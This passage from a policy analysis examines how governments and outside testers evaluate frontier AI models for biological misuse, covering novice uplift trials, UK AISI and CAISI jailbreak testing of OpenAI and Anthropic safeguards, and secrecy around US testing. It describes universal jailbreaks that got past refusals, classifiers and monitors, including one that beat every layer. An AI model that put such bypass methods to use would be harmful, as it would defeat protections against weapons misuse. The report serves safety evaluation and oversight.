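| Hong and colleagues | Complete three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) |
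| Hong and colleagues | Complete a typical laboratory task | Not applicable | Not applicable | Success rate 1.42 times as high (0.74 to 2.62) |

Models made no clear difference on only one set, a long virology design problem where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The critical essay *Novice Uplift?* gives this result more weight, calling the problem the only task that really tested dangerous capabilities, and stresses that 17% is still a low score. The point about the low score is fair, and it also counts against how Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, presents the study: "Years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours". The paper's acknowledgements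 name no outside funder. Both organisations build tests of this kind, so they have an interest in the tests seeming important.

Of the participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past refusals. This is weaker evidence that the safeguards were easy to bypass than if participants had said so.

### Why the two studies differ

The simplest explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill and visual judgment as well as knowledge. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

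That explanation is incomplete, because the models also failed at the part of Hong's trial that most resembled a computer task. To assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. This is consistent with UK AISI's finding that models struggle to complete a plasmid design.

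The studies also reward different behaviour. In Zhang's, participants could do well by copying the model's answer, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Models working alone often beat the novices using them, scoring 60.5% on LAB-Bench against 42.2% for novices with models. Much of the measured uplift therefore comes from novices passing on the model's own knowledge, with some losses. In laboratory work there is no answer to copy, and a beginner has to notice when the model's advice is wrong. That is hard without training, and following bad advice may waste days.

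A trial with 75 people in each of two groups can also miss real help on individual tasks if its headline result counts only people who complete all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, and so a 6.4% chance of completing all three. If a model raises the chance for each task to 50%, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, to 12.5%. In such a trial, about five people would finish without the model and about nine with it, a difference that could easily be luck.

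The gap is still real. A typical laboratory task would need an effect of about 3.5 times to match Zhang's change in accuracy, and the upper end of Hong's interval is 2.62. Part of the difference comes from comparing success rates as ratios, since the success rate can't triple on a task that 55% of people complete unaided. Odds have no such ceiling, but the odds of success in cell culture increased by a factor of about 1.8, well below 4.16.

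### Does a high score still warn?

Critics of biological testing had made a version of this argument before either study appeared. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached top scores on most of the public sets. The tests didn't measure the physical skill people acquire through practice, or the difficulty of obtaining a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. Hong's trial supports the objection about physical skill, but it didn't test the one about access because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

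Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They argued that hands-on laboratory skill may matter less than sceptics suppose, that many people already have access to laboratories, and that the tests cover a fair share of the steps needed to make a weapon. They also thought a company that can no longer show its model is harmless has reason to act before anyone proves it is harmful.

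Like CAISI in 2024, they think a tester learns more from a low score than from a high one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of models capable of helping an amateur build a weapon would beat experts on a test, and that 60% of models incapable of it would too. An observer initially estimates a 10% chance that a new model is capable. If the model scores below the experts, that estimate should fall to under 3%. If it beats them, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. UK AISI's tests could once give reassurance because models did badly on them. Now that every frontier model beats the experts at troubleshooting, the same tests can't support a claim that a model is safe or that it is dangerous.

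Rising scores are still a weak warning. The novices in Hong's trial got further through the procedure with models than without, and those models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, because newer systems make fewer errors with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using them. Someone with a little university biology may also gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. The trial found no sign of this among its participants, but it had little statistical power to detect it.

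Expert judgment is a poor substitute for measurement here. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the central tasks. They overestimated both groups, and the model group by far more. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that laboratory measurement has to be ongoing, because one trial only captures results at a single point in time.

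Such trials are too slow for pre-deployment testing. Hong's participants needed eight weeks, and the paper came out six months after they had finished. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory studies at intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each new model. Between trials, a tester could rely on quick question sets, provided it knew how well they predicted success in the laboratory. UK AISI is well placed to measure this because it has both private tests and laboratory studies with novices, but it has not yet published the comparison.

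## Government testing of biological safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

When every leading model beats the experts at troubleshooting, a developer can't easily argue that its model knows too little to be dangerous, so its case for safety has to rest on its safeguards. OpenAI was in this position in the summer of 2025, when it treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability in biology. UK AISI spent that summer trying to break both products' safeguards.

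On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describing their work with the American and British institutes. This work is the best-documented case of government findings changing an AI product, though most of the documentation comes from the companies.

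### How a safeguard test differs from an ability test

An ability test measures how much a model can do when it answers as fully as it can. Refusals distort the result, because a model that refuses scores the same as one that can't answer. In a safeguard test, the tester plays the attacker and tries to get answers that the company forbids. The result is a list of the methods that worked and the effort each one took.

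A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that the testers didn't find a weakness in the time they had. Safeguard results also go out of date faster than capability results, since a company can change its filters overnight. However, a company can fix a weakness in a safeguard, while it can do little about a high virology score except add more safeguards. Government findings are therefore most likely to have a visible effect when they concern safeguards.

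OpenAI trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology, and a second model reads them and blocks dangerous content. Software and staff look for users who repeatedly seek such content, and ban them. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, so it worries less about a single dangerous answer getting through than about a universal jailbreak, which is a method that works across a range of forbidden requests. UK AISI's main task was to find universal jailbreaks.

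### What the testers could see

OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the monitoring model's chain of thought, the reasoning it generates before its verdict. OpenAI switched off some defences so the testers could probe one layer at a time, and suspended the bans that would have locked them out.

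Anthropic gave both institutes access to versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, at several stages of model development. It shared safeguard prototypes, their design details, internal reports on them, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed rules on prohibited content. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and so tell whether a failed attack had come close to succeeding.

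The government testers had much more time than a pre-deployment test usually allows. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May until August, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic described a year of collaboration, with daily contact in critical phases.

### The faults at OpenAI

UK AISI started with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of defences. In four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported in July that it had patched all seven and would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. UK AISI had not yet retested the final version when the system card appeared.

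OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports that UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged most of the resulting content, but one attack got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the model was released. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would have set off numerous flags while developing the attack and would eventually have been banned.

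By September, OpenAI had counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. It didn't explain how these overlap with the seven universal attacks, so the two figures can't be added. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained the classifiers further. UK AISI also found faults that a test of the model alone would have missed, in which the product's configuration let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

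OpenAI had other people attacking GPT-5's biological safeguards at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison.

| Testers | Effort | What they found | Past every layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with doctorates in biology | About 380 hours in 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content | No: the monitor would have blocked all 3 |
| Participants on Gray Swan, a red-teaming platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports | None in a sample of 60 |
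| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours in one week | Several partial weaknesses | Possibly one, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | Part of a collaboration that began in May | Several jailbreaks of the model | Yes, one |

UK AISI was the only tester credited with a full bypass that kept the quality of the answers. It also had months of experience with the system and information that the others may not have had, so the table is weak evidence about whose staff were better. The table does suggest that testers with deep access and a long engagement find faults they would not find in a week of hard work.

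CAISI also had early access to both products, but OpenAI reports no CAISI findings on biological safeguards. CAISI's published contribution was finding two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic had the institutes test its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testing began before release and continued afterwards. The company gives five examples of what the testers found, but it doesn't give a total or separate the British findings from the American ones.

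Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses and improved its detection in response to others, which involved disguising requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem that a patch would not have solved, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. This redesign is the clearest sign of the testers' influence in either company's account, since it went well beyond fixing the weakness they had reported. The testers had also built software that turns weak attacks into stronger ones, and Anthropic was still using the software's latest output to improve the defences in September.

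Anthropic's post doesn't mention biology. It is still fairly safe to connect the classifiers to biology, because AISI lists them among the measures behind recent progress in safeguards and saw that progress particularly in biological misuse. But readers can't tell which of the five weaknesses would have given an attacker useful biological information, or how much.

The institutes also commented on how much evidence Anthropic required, how it monitored models after release and how quickly it could respond to problems. They identified places where Anthropic's account of the threat might need more support, but Anthropic doesn't disclose what they thought was missing. This feedback is closer to checking a developer's claim than anything in the biology sections of the 2024 joint reports.

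### How much assurance the repairs provide

The case for assurance is stronger for the safeguard tests than for the ability tests. UK AISI found serious faults in defences that OpenAI had subjected to more than 5,000 hours of other testing. OpenAI changed the product in response, which would not have happened if the findings had stayed inside government. The findings also show that the test had a good chance of catching a fault, so a later test that found none would provide some assurance.

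Neither company has published a clean test result. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, but testers could evidently still find one. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the seven attacks were found in each of the four rounds, so the number could have fallen from six in the first round to one in the last, or stayed steady throughout. Its published monitor scores don't show whether the safeguards improved either. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content in deliberately difficult examples, but OpenAI printed the same figure for both products because it had reused the monitor without testing it again.

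A standard method for estimating how many faults remain comes from ecology, where it is used to count animals. If two teams search independently and find *a* and *b* faults, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. If one team finds 10, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the estimate is 20 faults, of which the teams have found 14. If only 1 is on both lists, the estimate is 80, and most have not been found. Jailbreaks are harder to count than animals, and both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. Even so, outsiders would learn more from the overlap between UK AISI's findings and those of FAR.AI or the contractors than from the number of faults, and OpenAI could publish the overlap without describing any attack.

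A second weakness is that the companies largely defined what counted as a failure. OpenAI supplied the biological queries for the tests of ChatGPT agent, and UK AISI looked for misuse as defined by OpenAI's policies. Anthropic gave its testers specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging the answers. The institutes devised their own attacks, but if a company's policy had omitted a dangerous topic, the test could easily have omitted it too. OpenAI concedes that its policy boundaries may sometimes conflict with expert assessments.

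The companies also chose what to disclose. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST does the same, while crediting CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Because both institutes endorse the companies' accounts, outright falsehoods are unlikely, but selective disclosure is more plausible. For example, OpenAI's August system card shows that the company released GPT-5 before it finished patching an attack that beat every layer of safeguards, but its September post doesn't mention this.

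Much of OpenAI's remaining argument depends on banning accounts. The testers worked with bans switched off, so their attacks didn't test whether a ban would have stopped them in time. OpenAI did test its enforcement on two days of traffic from other red-teamers, and its staff reviewed and banned every active account. That is encouraging, but those red-teamers may not have been trying to avoid detection. Flags raised while someone develops an attack also offer less protection once the attack is published, because others can copy it without developing their own. OpenAI relies on a bug bounty and social media monitoring to catch such cases quickly.

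UK AISI has published one measurement of its own, comparing how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. The British government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

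The improvement is probably real, but the figure comes from one pair of unnamed systems, and a different expert or a luckier guess could have changed it considerably. Seven hours is also less than a day's work, though AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. However, its universal jailbreaks reliably produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, so the improvement doesn't extend to the whole industry.

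### Biological safeguard tests in 2026

Less public evidence is available for 2026. Up to late October, the year's entries in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* name no test of a closed commercial model's biological safeguards. The October study of data filtering concerned openly available protein models, whose developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded. In February UK AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in May it began a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

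The New York Times report on UK AISI in May included the institute's statement that it had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, though some or all of those tests may date from earlier years. UK AISI also continued to work on OpenAI's models, testing *GPT-5.5*'s safeguards against hacking and *GPT-5.6*'s alignment and monitorability (how well people can oversee a model by following its reasoning).

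Governments may have run biology tests without publishing the results. UK AISI left it to the companies to describe its 2025 work in detail, and it may have done more since then that neither it nor the companies have described. SecureBio, a private organisation, has been more open. It assessed the biological safeguards of a named OpenAI model after the model's limited release and published the work itself in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

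Early access is especially valuable for this kind of testing. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before releasing it in September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute therefore lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

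## CAISI's agreements and its mostly unpublished results

Since the White House asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI, CAISI has had easier access to American models than its British counterpart has. It has agreements with five companies and has completed dozens of evaluations since 2024, but it has published little of what it found. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing.

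### What the companies agreed to

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that they did not provide for telling the public about the testing. CAISI could therefore apparently have chosen not to publish the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

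On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can test them in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's interagency group of experts on AI and national security.

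In principle, this set-up is very good for testing biology. Public benchmarks have to leave out whatever would help someone build a weapon, so they test related skills instead, as does LAB-Bench, which CAISI has used. Officials with security clearances can ask models about the dangerous work itself and compare the answers with classified information. A company would struggle to build such a test on its own, so government testing would have a good chance of catching something the developer had missed. But NIST's announcement doesn't mention biology, and outsiders can't tell whether CAISI has ever tested it in a classified setting.

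NIST lists three purposes for the agreements: sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. It does not list public assurance. The product improvements could make a model safer, as UK AISI's work on OpenAI's filters did. The third purpose is only to inform the government.

### More than 40 evaluations

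By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased models. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 account for at most two of the evaluations. NIST's announcement includes no results, so readers can't tell whether the evaluations found anything alarming. It also omits how many covered biology, how many led to a written report, and how often CAISI disagreed with a developer.

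The developers' system cards don't supply the missing results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. OpenAI's 2025 accounts of its biological safeguards had the same pattern.

CAISI may simply have found less. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, even counting a loan that brings CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. CAISI may also have found faults that it classified or that the companies chose not to publish. Its results might also concern the models' capabilities, which a list of vulnerabilities wouldn't include.

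NIST also works on biology through a consortium of about 280 outside organisations, which it relaunched in 2026 with a task group on chemical and biological security. The consortium has been no more open. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since setting it up in 2024.

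In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources. White House officials also had CAISI take down the announcement of the May agreements, but its internal testing continued.

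Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI also supported CAISI in talks with the administration. The company may have valued good technical feedback, or it may have preferred dealing with a small civilian body without powers rather than with the security agencies. Either way, depending on support from a company it examines is a little awkward for CAISI.

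CAISI had still not resumed publishing results in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), although members of Congress had been asking why since August. It also had no permanent leader. The White House had removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

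Critics of this arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could be true. The evidence comes from two anonymous people who described an informal request, but CAISI has little protection if officials do pressure it, because no statute sets out its duties. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

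The June instruction can't fully explain the missing results, because CAISI had been testing models for well over a year by then and already tended to keep its results inside government.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order behind all this on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a test that works in four steps:

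1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning chiefly skill at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, determines when a model's capabilities make it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
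4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies in charge must consult several bodies, including NIST. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it rules out mandatory licensing of models.

It doesn't mention biology or chemistry either. Only a model's hacking ability determines whether it is covered, so one that was superb at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. This gap may be smaller in practice, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, and a model that could help someone build a weapon will often be a strong hacker too. Once a model is covered, the order doesn't restrict what the agencies may examine, so they could use some of the 30 days for biology. But they don't have to, and with limited time they would presumably start with the order's subject.

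The order provides for at most 30 days of access, or 20 to 22 working days, which is about the EU code's minimum for most outside evaluations. The scheme's criteria are already too narrow for biology. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if its criteria are too narrow, the review is too short or major developers decline to take part.

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The director must consult other officials, but nobody outside government with the right expertise can catch an error. If the threshold were too high, for example, dangerous models would never count as covered, the agencies might never receive them, and the mistake would go undetected. The government also has an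 interest in the models as a customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

Liu's criticism concerns hacking tests. In biology, the company usually both sets the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it, as Anthropic does with its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. CAISI could separate these roles without any new legal power by publishing its own judgment of whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold.

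### The August framework and the September accord

The order required a voluntary framework for these reviews by 1 August. Officials finished it on time and have kept it confidential. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a government briefing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, which fits the order much better than biological testing would. There is still some chance that the framework covers biology, because Semafor also reported that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI's evaluations have included biology.

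Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". CBS News also reported that Anthropic had just disclosed shutting down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account of its users, but if it is roughly right, a review confined to hacking leaves out a danger that a leading developer is already dealing with.

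In a letter dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

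There is also doubt about how voluntary the reviews are. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to de facto licensing. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But its point about incentives is sound, because a company that has seen a competitor's models withdrawn from public use has good reason to comply with a government request.

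Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both decisions. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the evaluations apparently had little influence on what followed. The episode is good evidence that the American government can stop a model, so a bad test result could now have consequences, but it gives little reason to think that test results determine when the government steps in.

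In late September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers biology. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It commits each company to monitoring its models in areas like "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026). Under the accord, an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that the company's controls work, and a committee of its board receives the reports.

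None of these layers includes a government test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so any gaps in the company's policy would also be gaps in the audit. The accord could still do some good if the auditors are capable and the boards listen to them. The signatories also acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. But the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance.

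| Arrangement | Is biology covered? | Who tests? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Yes in 2024; NIST's 2026 announcement doesn't mention it | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Very little, and no new reports since June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned | Security agencies; the NSA's director decides which models are covered | The benchmarking is classified |
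| August framework | Probably not, but the text is confidential | Federal agencies | No results required |
| September accord | Yes, as a risk for companies to monitor | The company and an outside auditor | Reports go to the company's board |

### What a published result would give away

Withholding biology results is easier to justify than withholding the framework, because the results could help an attacker. The tasks and the model's best answers might amount to instructions, and an attacker could use a ranking of named products to choose which one to use. A list of the risks that agencies test for would not help an attacker.

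A breakdown by stage of the work could be even more useful, because it would show an amateur when to trust the model. The beginners in Active Site's trial could not easily spot the models' bad advice on assembling DNA. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them for testing later models.

The dangers of publishing results are real, but they vary with the test. Developers already publish virology scores for named models, so a CAISI score on the same questions would add almost nothing for an attacker. The danger is greater when experts with access to secret information write and grade the tasks, because an attacker could learn from a high score that the government considers the model's advice sound. Unfortunately, a clean result from those same experts would also reassure the public most.

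The public can't rely on a test result it never sees. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". A defender of secrecy could reply that the public doesn't need to see the result because officials would step in if it were bad, so an ordinary release is a sign that the model passed.

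That is a reasonable argument, but it depends heavily on how often officials would act. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that an outsider sees a 10% chance that a developer's claim is false, and that a test would catch 80% of false claims and raise no false alarms. If CAISI published a clean result, the outsider's doubt would fall to about 2%. If CAISI published nothing, but officials would visibly intervene after half of all bad results, an ordinary release should reduce the doubt only to about 6%. If they would intervene after one bad result in ten, the doubt should stay above 9%, and the public would gain almost no assurance from the test.

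Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these cases. The June export controls were a response to hacking ability, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. When officials intervene for political reasons, both a delay and a smooth release also reveal less about the model.

### Publishing the conclusion without the tasks

CAISI and UK AISI have each done part of what a compromise would need. In 2024 CAISI named the models it tested and explained its method, but it used a public benchmark. UK AISI's trends report drew on private tests without naming the models. Neither has published a private biology test result together with the model's name and the developer's claim about it.

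Such a statement could be short. It would identify the model and version, how long CAISI had it and whether the safeguards were on. It would give the number of tasks, the number of experts in the comparison group and who wrote the questions. It would also state the developer's claim, for example that the model falls below CB-2, and whether CAISI found evidence against it. None of this would reveal how to grow a virus. If CAISI's finding matched the developer's claim, an attacker would learn nothing about the model's level that the developer hadn't already announced.

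Publishing a finding that contradicted the developer would be riskier, since it would alert attackers that a model is more useful to them than the company had admitted. Computer security researchers commonly handle this problem by telling the company first and the public after the flaw is fixed. CAISI and OpenAI did roughly this with the two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. For a biological finding, CAISI could publish after the company had strengthened its safeguards or restricted access to the model.

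CAISI would have to commit to publishing before it knew the results. Otherwise officials could release the reassuring findings and withhold the rest, and readers who suspected this would be right to discount the good news. If even short statements about single models seemed too risky, yearly totals would still be useful. CAISI could report how many models it had tested for biology, how many times it had disagreed with the developer and how many of those disagreements had led to a change. Totals would give no assurance about a particular product, but they would show outsiders roughly how often the tests find a problem.

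The government could also let a few more people see the full results. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for the hacking tests, while agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu admits that review would add time and cost. The same approach could work for biology, with cleared specialists reading CAISI's evidence and stating publicly whether they agree with its conclusion.

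However, Liu's candidates are less independent of the government than of the companies. They already work under contract to the Defense Department, and the NSA is part of that department. A panel on biology should include people who don't depend on the agency whose work they check.

In March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If that work succeeds, a government might be able to test a company's model on secret biology tasks without showing them to the company, though officials would still have to decide what to disclose publicly.

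## Claude Mythos 5.1 and the loss of early UK access

On 16 June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Eleven weeks later Anthropic released the next Mythos model, which UK AISI had not tested. CAISI had instructions not to publish, so UK AISI would have been the government tester most likely to tell the public anything about the model.

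Anthropic releases models of this class in two forms that share the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fable is for general use and has filters that block risky work in biology and hacking. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its skill at hacking. The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June.

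On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ban covered foreigners working for American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak that bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards against finding software vulnerabilities, so the dispute seems to have been about hacking, not biology.

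The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 according to the unnamed source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic and those organisations no longer needed an export licence for their non-American staff, but companies not on the approved list still did. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions, 18 days after imposing them.

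As worded, the order covered British officials like any other foreigners. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so any interruption was short. But British officials had seen how quickly a letter from the US government could end access. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing the newest models would mean for Britain. This comes from Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's later story on Mythos 5.1.

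### Three weeks in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted American organisations on 1 September. In its announcement, the company described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not been given the model before its release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

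It was an important model to miss. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an independent commentary, ranks Fable 5.1 as comfortably the most capable publicly available model at its release.

OpenAI did let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before starting to release it on 3 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro on about 9 September that the testing had happened "only last week". If that was literally true, it took place in the few days before the launch, but the spokesperson may have been speaking loosely. The spokesperson did not indicate whether the tests covered biology.

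Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not clarify the matter when the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked him about the Financial Times report in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and might also help to keep people safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* covered both views. It also suggested that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, since UK AISI had just tested Astra, and that the next launch would show which it was.

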